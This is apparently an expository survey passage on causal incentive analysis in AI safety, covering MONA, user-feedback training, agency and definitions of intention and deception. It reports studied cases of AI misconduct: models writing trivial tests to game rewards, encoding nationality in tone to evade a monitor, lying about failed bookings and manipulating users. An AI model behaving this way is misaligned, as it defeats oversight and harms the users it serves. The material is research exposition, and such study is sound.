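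The second experiment simulated a content recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks learned to predict which articles users would click, and at regular intervals copies of the most successful networks replaced the least successful. This favoured networks that made their users' preferences more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues then treated users' preferences as delicate and recalculated the networks' success with those preferences held at a baseline. Preferences drifted less, with little effect on the accuracy of the recommendations, and training took less than 15% longer.

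### Why harm can remain without an incentive

Users' preferences still drifted in that simulation, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so a system that recommends well will shift their tastes whether or not it gains from the shift. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part of the environment is also stable, so that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare something stable in this sense to a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but not if you fumble at random.

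The same problem arises in the variant of the recommender example where polarising posts score highest even when the user's opinions are held fixed. A recommender with a path-specific objective would still show these posts, and the user would become polarised as a side effect.

Farquhar and colleagues think stability is a reasonable assumption for the computer that runs a reward function, and perhaps for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many directions. But they know of no general way to prove it. Proving that a system is stable would mean ruling out bad outcomes from all the ordinary things an agent might do, whereas a single bad outcome can show that it is unstable.

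### MONA and language models that write their own tests

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to language models in *MONA*, which presents a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that combines at least two steps. For example, an early step might weaken the check that a later step has to pass.

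Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the reward for that step plus the discounted rewards for later steps:

r_i + γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} + …

MONA adjusts each action to increase only

rᴵ_i + rᴬ_i,

where rᴵ_i is the immediate reward and rᴬ_i is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. In practice, the researchers divide each recorded episode into single steps and train on each step separately. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognizes as promising. The overseer has to judge the action without seeing what it actually led to.

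In the first task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The reward depended on the share of the tests the program passed, with a small penalty for length.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was gaming the tests it wrote. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later in training, its programs usually returned a constant. The model trained with MONA wrote more varied tests and solved the sorting problem correctly. It earned less reward than the other model but did better on high-quality tests that neither model saw in training.

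This is close to tampering with a reward function. The tests determine the reward for the program, so the path from writing the tests to that later reward has the same form as A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. But here the designers deliberately gave the model this influence.

The second task was to approve or reject invented loan applications. The model summarized each application, then decided from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer (accept Welsh applicants, reject English ones), while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

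MONA reached roughly this ceiling. Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize in either model's summaries. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality in the applications, which sharply reduced that model's performance but hardly changed the MONA model's.

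### What the diagrams contribute to MONA

Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams in one figure and one short theorem. In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, paths run from the current action through all later states to all later rewards. In the diagram for MONA, later rewards are not utility nodes for the current action. Under the theorem, a MONA agent has an instrumental control incentive on its current state, immediate reward and approval, but not on later states or rewards.

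The proof applies the graphical test from 2021, which shows only that a graph admits an incentive, so the half of the theorem about the incentives an agent *has* is worded too strongly. The safety argument relies on the other half, about later states and rewards, which is sound. But that half concerns the training objective, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model might still carry out a multi-step hack, either by accident or because it has acquired another goal.

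The method also does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. And it does not remove the incentive to mislead the overseer about how useful an action will be.

An agent trained with MONA will generally earn less of the measured reward, and it may miss good strategies that its overseer cannot appreciate. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could learn such a move. They proved that it finds the best policy if the overseer has perfect foresight, and that it does at least as well as an expert if approval reflects accurate estimates of how the expert would do after the agent's action. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time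 because developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

### When approval depends on outcomes

The choice of overseer was critical. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used the resulting reward as approval for the summary. The hack returned, and the summary's tone led the frozen model to use nationality without any sign that it was doing so. This happened because, in the diagram, this kind of approval restores a path from the summary, through a decision, to a reward that the summary's author receives.

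*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the overseer's role in a simpler setting, a grid world from the original paper. The agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent can tamper with the inputs of the reward process by blocking the camera with one box, and then push both boxes in. In the original team's data, a standard policy-gradient algorithm led to this hack 91.5% of the time and to the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

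Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with classifiers that learned to estimate whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to a hack. The best version produced no hacking, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training, since these runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Because the agent seldom completed the task, the result provides little evidence about whether a learned overseer would prevent hacking in a competent agent.

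A more radical proposal is to reward no outcomes at all. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns only to estimate how probable statements are, given a fixed body of data. The effects of its answers never feed back into training, so training gives it no direct incentive to influence the world. A separate layer of ordinary code supplies any planning and blocks outputs when the predictor's estimated probability of harm is too high. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but the proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with. They also leave open how to convert ordinary text into the carefully labelled statements the method requires.

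### Models that learned to manipulate users

Training a model on users' ratings creates an incentive for it to influence those users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cited the reward-tampering analysis for this point and tested it on the language models of the time. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, on approval and disapproval from simulated users.

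Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful behaviour in all four situations tested. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had succeeded. When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it left out the dangers, because users who went ahead gave higher ratings later in the conversation. It agreed with extreme political views and encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. This training also made larger models more harmful, including Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

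In another experiment, only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and gave them the harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The optimal policy for the earlier recommender singled out impressionable users in the same way. A model that can tell the groups apart can win one group's approval without losing the other's, so targeting even a tiny group can increase its reward.

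The safeguards were unreliable. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some cases. In the booking task, this filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model began talking users out of travelling instead.

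The four situations involve different paths, which affects the remedies that could help. MONA is meant to prevent two-step strategies, such as giving advice that changes what a user does and so raises later ratings. It would not remove the incentive in the therapy conversations, because each consisted of a single reply and a single rating. A path-specific objective might help with the false bookings if the designer declared the user's beliefs delicate, but someone would have to estimate what the user would have believed after an honest reply.

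The users were simulated, and some of their ratings were deliberately unrealistic. The later work by Højmark and colleagues on reward-seeking involved a much stronger model, OpenAI's o3, but did not test whether the model would manipulate users to get better ratings.

### Did the diagrams predict these results?

The reward-tampering analysis came years before the language-model experiments, and it identified the right kind of path. But one can predict without a diagram that a system trained on a score may learn to influence the score. The researchers also designed their tasks so that hacking would be rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues made nationality perfectly predict the right answer in the loan task, and in the programming task they told Gemini that it was a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve. Hacking that appeared under these conditions supports the theory only weakly.

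The comparisons between training methods are better evidence. In the language-model tasks, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards for each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning linked the first step to the reward for the second. Removing that link prevented the hack, and approval based on outcomes brought it back. In the camera grid, MONA corrected an agent that started out hacking every time, which suggests that it changes what training reinforces as well as what the agent tries. The diagrams imply this pattern, and the experiments could have failed to show it. Still, Farquhar and colleagues published the theorem and the experiments together, so this was not a forecast.

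Other results show that a possible incentive is a poor guide to what a model will learn. In one run of the loan task, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. An optimal agent would have mentioned it openly, but the model kept hiding it in the tone of its summaries, probably because earlier safety training had made it reluctant to bring up nationality.

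In another experiment, two agents could have earned more by agreeing in advance who would win each auction in a series. They tried several ways of coordinating but always went back to bidding against each other, perhaps because the training set-up was too complicated. Williams and colleagues likewise found that training on longer conversations, of up to ten turns, was too unstable to make their models noticeably more harmful, even though longer conversations give a model more opportunities to influence the user.

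None of these experiments calculated an instrumental control incentive. The loan experiment came closest to a causal measurement, but changing an applicant's nationality only tests whether one trained model responds to it. To measure what the model gained by controlling the summary, researchers would have to replace each summary with one that a different first step would have produced, let the model decide from that, and compare the rewards.

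## When a system counts as an agent

Incentive analysis starts from a diagram whose decision and utility nodes are already labelled. A labelling mistake can hide an incentive, as when a diagram of the earlier actor-critic system leaves out the actor's decision. *Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar and four colleagues, proposes a way to work out the labels from experiments. It appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2023.

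### A causal definition of agency

Kenton and his co-authors define an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects on the world. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that agents are moved by reasons. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would choose a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

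Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise (X). The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Going right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

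and going left with probability 0.30. If q drops to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. It will also go left if the floor becomes so slippery that p drops to 0.25, because choosing left will then usually take it right.

### Mechanism variables

The ordinary causal graph, D → X → U, doesn't show that the mouse's policy depends on p and q. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each variable in the graph, which they call an object-level variable, with a mechanism variable that specifies how it depends on its parents. They mark mechanism variables with a tilde, so D̃ is the mouse's policy, X̃ is the slipperiness of the floor (p), and Ũ is the distribution of the cheese (q).

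A mechanised causal graph contains both object-level variables and mechanism variables. Each mechanism has an arrow to its own object-level variable, and arrows may also connect mechanisms to each other. The mouse's graph has the arrows X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃, which run from the mechanisms for the consequences of the choice back to the policy.

This backward influence makes sense if the mouse plays many rounds. An intervention on a mechanism changes the ice or the cheese in every round, so the mouse can learn about the change and adjust. An intervention on an object-level variable, such as picking the mouse up and putting it in another square, affects a single round after the mouse has finished learning. The mouse's policy therefore stays the same, as in the definition of a response incentive.

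### From experiments to decisions and utilities

The procedure takes a list of variables and the results of interventions on them, and produces a labelled diagram in four steps:

1. For each ordered pair of variables, hold all the others fixed and vary the first. If the second responds, draw an arrow between them.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, W̃ → Ṽ, change the rules for W's children so that they no longer depend on W. Then vary W̃ again. If Ṽ still responds, W matters for its own sake and not just as a means to something else.
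3. Restore those rules, and change the rules for V's children so that they no longer depend on V. If Ṽ stops responding to W̃, it was responding because of what V could bring about. An arrow that passes this check and the previous one is a "terminal" arrow.
4. Wherever there is a terminal arrow W̃ → Ṽ, label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

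For the mouse, Ũ → D̃ is terminal. Step 2 changes nothing because U has no children, and a mouse whose choice doesn't affect its position has no reason to respond to where the cheese is. X̃ → D̃ fails step 2, because the ice is irrelevant if the mouse's position doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese. The procedure therefore labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance node.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct diagram under five assumptions:

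- Each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group, separate from those of other agents, with at least one decision and one utility.
- Agents respond optimally to every change in the mechanisms, which requires that they know about it.
- An agent that is indifferent between several optimal policies always breaks the tie in the same way.
- Only decisions have terminal arrows into their mechanisms.
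- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

When a human and a robot share a utility, the first assumption fails and the procedure merges them into one agent.

Arrows between mechanisms can also make the graphical tests for incentives unreliable. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. No path then runs from the posts through the user's later opinions to the utility, so the test finds no instrumental control incentive. But if developers build the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to posts will change the predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. *Discovering Agents* interprets this as goal-directed influence on the user, and concludes that the graphical tests are reliable only when no variables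 except decisions have mechanisms that depend on other mechanisms.

### Thermostats and thermometers

Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that in reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy is frozen after training.

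A thermometer is a harder case because its label depends on which variables the modeller includes. Its designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint determines the thermometer, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. If the model includes all three variables, the procedure labels the blueprint a decision, the thermometer a chance node, and the correctness of the readings a utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, a change in the temperature scale leads directly to a different thermometer, so the procedure labels the thermometer a decision. If the modeller leaves out correctness instead, the procedure labels the thermometer a utility.

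Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference. The question of whether a system is an agent therefore has no single answer, which is tolerable if the modeller states the frame.

The experimenter also has to know which variables are mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows that one can draw essentially the same model of a mouse with or without mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent only in the version with them. Two of the researchers, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, had worked on the original procedure. The paper proposes a graded measure of goal-directedness that doesn't require telling mechanism variables from other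 variables.

In a comment on the *Discovering Agents* announcement, Ryan Carey raised a similar problem and wondered whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt replied that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. He hoped to find an account of "proper agents", which can adapt without another round of evolution, design or training.

Everitt also pointed out that repetition gives a natural way to identify mechanisms. For example, a program might repeatedly choose between slot machines and see what each one pays. The payout rule determines the early payouts, and these determine how the program chooses later. Merging the rounds into one gives an arrow from the payout mechanism to the program's policy.

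### Applying the definition to language models

Adaptation can be fast or slow. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues compare a person who puts on a coat with a species that evolves warmer fur over many generations. A language model can change slowly, when developers retrain it, or quickly, when it uses new information in its context (the text it is processing). Whether the model counts as an agent under the definition can depend on which kind of change we consider.

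The predictions of a network trained only to predict text affect its score but not the text. If developers reversed the scoring so that improbable tokens scored well, a retrained network would learn to predict improbable tokens. The network and its training process together are therefore an agent whose utility is the score. A frozen network would make the same predictions under the new scoring rule. It can still adapt to patterns in context, such as the words "red" and "blue" being swapped throughout a document, but it would do this even if its predictions had no effect on anything. This adaptation therefore fails step 3.

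The assistant in the earlier example was trained on users' ratings. Once users became more sceptical, balanced advice earned better ratings than one-sided advice. Retraining would change the assistant's policy, so the assistant together with its training is an agent. Without retraining, the assistant will keep giving one-sided advice unless something in the conversation leads it to change.

Suppose a language-model agent is writing a report with a tool that overwrites a file. Halfway through, it learns from a message that the tool now adds text to the end of the file instead. If the model starts clearing the file before each save, it has adapted without retraining. To pass step 3, it must also stop adapting this way when it knows that saving has no effect on the report.

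| System | If retraining or redesign counts | If only adaptation during use counts |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Agent, together with its designers | Not an agent |
| Text predictor | Agent, together with its training | Not an agent |
| Assistant trained on ratings | Agent, together with its training | Agent only if it adjusts to what it learns about the user in order to get better ratings |
| Tool-using model | Agent, together with its training | Agent if it changes its actions in order to complete the task |

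Even in the last case, the answer depends on what we count as one decision. If every tool call is a separate decision, the model's rule for later calls changes when the tool changes, as in the slot-machine example. If the whole task is one decision, the message about the tool is only an observation, and the frozen model's rule for responding to observations stays the same.

Roman Leventov, a commenter on *Discovering Agents*, criticized its assumption that policies change only between rounds, since people can change theirs in response to a single event. A language-model agent that reads that a tool has changed and makes a new plan raises the same difficulty.

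### Evidence from changed environments

Nobody appears to have published a test of the procedure on a language model. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues call it theoretical rather than practical. Even the mouse's graph has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test under many settings of the other variables. If retraining counts as adaptation, each new setting of the mechanisms could require another training run. Everitt has said that the experiment is valuable mainly because somebody could run it in principle, which makes informal arguments about agents more precise.

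The closest experiment is by Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They gave language-model agents tasks that involved typing commands into a computer, then changed the environment so that a strategy that had worked before would fail, though every task remained solvable. For example, they might make a folder read-only.

On one set of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, and that of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 78.6% to 29.4%. When the initial instructions described the change, the models recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average. The test with this description is closer to the causal definition of an agent, which concerns systems that know how the world has changed.

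Models often noticed the change without revising their strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognized it in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) likewise found that leading models struggled when the functions of their tools were reassigned, and that more reasoning did not eliminate the difficulty.

Retraining can improve how well a model adapts during use. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary tasks, and it solved 11.1% of unfamiliar tasks in changed environments. When half of the training tasks had changed environments, it solved between 27.6% and 29.5%, depending on how the researchers chose the tasks.

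Successful agents very rarely got around the change without adapting to it, so their success is good evidence that language models can adapt their behaviour to a changed environment. But the researchers measured only success rates, and did not check whether the adaptation disappeared when the agents' actions could no longer affect the outcome. They therefore tested for the kind of response that step 1 detects, but not for terminal arrows. The failures also show that these models violate the proof's assumption of optimal behaviour, so the procedure is not guaranteed to label them correctly.

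### Agents or cultural technologies?

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that treating large models as intelligent agents is a fundamental misconception. They compare the models to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have accumulated. On this view, a chatbot's personality is a useful fiction, like a character in a folk tale. Somebody who asks the chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers.

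They contrast this with people and other animals, which act on a changing world, revise their models of it as evidence accumulates, and come up with new goals. They accept that an artificial system could do these things one day, but deny that scaling up large models will produce such a system. Farrell and Shalizi restated the position in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

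The causal definition offers a reply to part of this argument. A model that changes its actions when their consequences change can count as an agent, even if it learned everything it knows from human writing. The comparison with bureaucracies doesn't rule out agency either, since *Agency from a causal perspective* counts governments and football teams as agents. A model could be both a cultural technology and an agent, depending on how people use it. The description of large models as systems that simply sample and generate text fits a bare text predictor better than it fits GPT-5.5 working around an unexpected obstacle.

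The definition is less informative about self-motivation, because none of its four steps tests where a goal came from. An agent can adapt skilfully in pursuit of a goal that somebody else gave it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) adopts a stricter definition, which requires the objective to belong to the system itself. It notes that a model's training and prompt could fully explain an objective that seems to be the model's own. To its authors' knowledge, no experiment on deceptive behaviour has ruled this out.

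## Intention, deception and manipulation

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable but act for some other reason. Most accounts of deception, and many of manipulation, depend on why an agent acted, so they also need a definition of intention.

### Intended effects and side effects

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention by asking what an agent would do if an outcome were certain anyway. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurance pays 100 and the garage is worth 30 to Bob (invented numbers), the fire leaves him 70 better off. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would do better to keep the garage and still collect the 100, so he intends to get the money. If something else were going to wreck Alice's car, he would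 still start the fire, so the damage to the car is a side effect that he foresaw but did not intend.

The causal definition of intention corresponds to what lawyers call direct intent. The law sometimes also recognizes indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. Somebody who blows up a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends to kill the passengers, but does not intend to kill them under the causal definition.

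Formally, let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative from a chosen reference set, and U total utility. A setting is one combination of values for the background variables. The definition looks for a set of variables Y, and settings W, for which

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{Y_π|W}].

On the right-hand side, the agent follows the alternative policy, but in the settings W the variables in Y take the values they would have had under π. If the inequality holds, those outcomes are reason enough to choose π over π̂. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if the outcome belongs to such a Y, the setting belongs to the W for that outcome, and no smaller Y or W would satisfy the inequality. The last requirement excludes the damage to Alice's car. Guaranteeing both the payment and the damage would satisfy the inequality, but so would guaranteeing the payment alone.

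Most of this structure comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They show why sets of outcomes are needed with the example of a man who plants a bomb to kill two people and would do it for either death alone. He would still plant the bomb if one of them were going to die anyway, but not if both were, so he intends both deaths.

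Which effects count as intended also depends on the reference set, the alternatives with which a choice is compared. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both effects if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay.

The earlier recommender system shows that what an agent intends can depend on the modeller's choice of variables. Polarising posts brought 12 clicks from an impressionable user. If the user's opinions were going to shift anyway, neutral posts would bring 5 + 8 = 13, so the system intends to shift them. In the variant where polarising posts bring 14 clicks, neutral posts would still bring only 13 if the shift were guaranteed, but they would also bring 14 if today's 6 clicks were guaranteed too. Like the bomber, the system has two reasons and intends both effects. This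 conclusion requires separate variables for today's and tomorrow's clicks. If the diagram has only a total, guaranteeing that total is enough to make neutral posts equally good, and the shift in opinions becomes a side effect.

### Intending only what one can cause

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intends to bring about an outcome only if it is the best one possible under the agent's policy. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a recommender system whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. This is the best possible outcome for the system, though it cannot make anyone fall asleep. On the older definition, the system intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep.

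Restricting the settings avoids this result. In the earlier example, the assistant's one-sided advice convinced 80% of users and its balanced advice 40%. Suppose one-sided advice convinces everyone whom balanced advice would have convinced. The assistant then intentionally convinces the 40% of users for whom its choice made the difference, but not the 40% whom either answer would have convinced. This is a counterfactual claim about individual users, so success rates alone cannot establish it.

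Ward and colleagues prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. The agent's own model matters because an agent can cause an outcome it wants by accident. For example, a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him might accidentally run over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He caused his uncle's death, but he did not intend to kill him that way.

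The graphical test for intention is the same as for an instrumental control incentive, so we cannot tell from a graph whether an agent with the incentive also has the intention.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

Nobody can easily inspect a neural network's own model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. Let Γ(M) be the policy that a system adopts in environment M. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if making that outcome certain, in the relevant settings, changes the policy:

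Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_{Y_π|W}).

The same minimality conditions apply, but the observer does not need to know the system's utility. The two definitions agree if the system responds optimally to every intervention and keeps its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative. Without these assumptions, a system could change its behaviour for an unrelated reason and still pass the test.

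Ward and colleagues first apply the test to agents that others had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs right and collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent that had trained with coins in many places changed course, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

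### Tests on GPT-4 and other language models

Ward and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for intention by adding a sentence to its prompt to make some outcome certain. In one prompt, a user feared a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency services and not to self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. This change meant that, by the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended the user to seek emergency help.

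In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user had mentioned an apple. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the conversation towards monkeys until the user said "monkey", then towards bananas.

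A third case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4. Any prompt could have such side effects, which is why a control like the apple is valuable.

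In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) extended the test from these individual demonstrations to multiple-choice questions written by GPT-4. In one, a user has a headache, and the model can suggest a painkiller, rest or alcohol. The prompt then adds that the user has already taken a painkiller. A model scores a point if it picks a helpful option the first time and a different helpful option the second time. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Sonnet, and the largest Llama and Mistral models came close to perfect scores, while the smallest models did worst.

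The researchers also tested whether models would intentionally use unethical means to an end. In one scenario, the goal was to get the user a better job, but the only suitable job belonged to the user's boss. To show this intention, a model had to suggest spreading rumours about the boss, and then stop suggesting it when other jobs were available. No model did this consistently.

A high score on the headache question depends partly on a model's basic ability to avoid repeating useless advice, so a model that fails may lack that ability rather than the intention to help. GPT-4 also answered questions it had written itself, a circularity that Ward, Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

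### A causal definition of deception

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt define deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

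- S intentionally causes T's decision
- T believes φ, and φ is false
- S does not believe φ

Belief is defined here by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false.

The example is a war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats. T sees S's choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack and 1 point for taking the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). T's policy is to attack only if S retreats.

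If S behaves honestly, it averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 points. If it always defends, it averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. But if T were certain not to attack, S would average 3 points by behaving honestly. So when S is weak, it defends in order to prevent an attack. T believes that S is strong, because T holds back as it would if it had seen that S was strong, and would attack if it saw that S was weak. All three conditions hold, so a weak S deceives T.

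The example also shows that, when belief is inferred from behaviour, a good bluffer can look like an agent that knows nothing. S observes its own strength, but because it defends whether it is strong or weak, it counts as having no belief about that strength. The definition still classifies this as deception because it only requires that S lack the false belief.

Because S must intend to cause T's decision, the graphical test for intention requires a directed path from S's decision through T's decision to S's utility. T also must not observe the truth directly, or it would attack whenever S was weak.

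One remedy is to train S with a path-specific objective, which removes the path from S's decision to T's. In the war game, S then learned the best honest policy. But in a second game, S could score only by telling T which of three numbers to bet on, and 10% of the time it could gain more by misreporting the number. With the path removed, S had no reason to tell T anything and learned nothing useful.

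Sahbane and colleagues instead tried shielding, which checks each candidate policy for deception and rejects those that fail. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games, while training without a safeguard produced deception in both. The method requires a complete causal model, a safe policy to start from and a check of every possible setting. These requirements would be difficult to meet for a language model.

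Other researchers define deception without referring to intention. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) cites the causal work but leaves out intention because researchers have not settled whether it is a useful concept for language models. These definitions are easier to apply and may be enough for judging risk, but they are less useful for predicting when a system will stop misleading people.

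### Manipulation, deception and persuasion

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, do not settle on a single definition of manipulation. They identify four properties on which definitions draw:

- **Incentive:** influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective.
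- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** the person is worse off than they would otherwise have been.

They use instrumental control incentives to define the first property precisely, and suggest the procedure from *Discovering Agents* as one way to test the second. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Manipulation is covert, whereas in persuasion and coercion people know that somebody is trying to influence them. They accept the influence in persuasion but not in coercion.

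Suppose that a travel assistant earns commission on train tickets and acts to stop a user from flying:

| What the assistant does | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Falsely reports that the airline has cancelled the flight | Deception |
| Lists real plane crashes so that the user overestimates the danger | Deception without a false statement |
| Dwells on the hours already spent planning the train journey, so that the user feels unable to change course | Manipulation without a false belief, if the user doesn't notice the tactic |
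| Explains that the train is cheaper and discloses the commission | Persuasion |
| Withholds a refund unless the user takes the train | Coercion |

Each of the four properties causes difficulties. A definition of manipulation that didn't require intent would include a system that happened to influence somebody while trying random actions. Carroll and colleagues note that the law is divided on this requirement, since market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. A definition that didn't require harm could include a program that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn, but deciding what counts as harm requires value judgements, especially about political beliefs.

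### A repeated myth and a flattering answer

Suppose a language model tells a user that people use only 10% of their brains, because the myth is common in its training text. To test whether the model intends to mislead the user, we would check whether it gives the same answer when the user is certain to believe the myth already. A model that merely continues text in a likely way would give the same answer, so it does not intend to mislead anyone. To test whether the model believes the myth, we could ask it about the effects of brain injuries. If it reasons as though most of the brain were idle, it is mistaken. If it reasons correctly, its answers are inconsistent, but this still isn't deception because the model doesn't intend to mislead.

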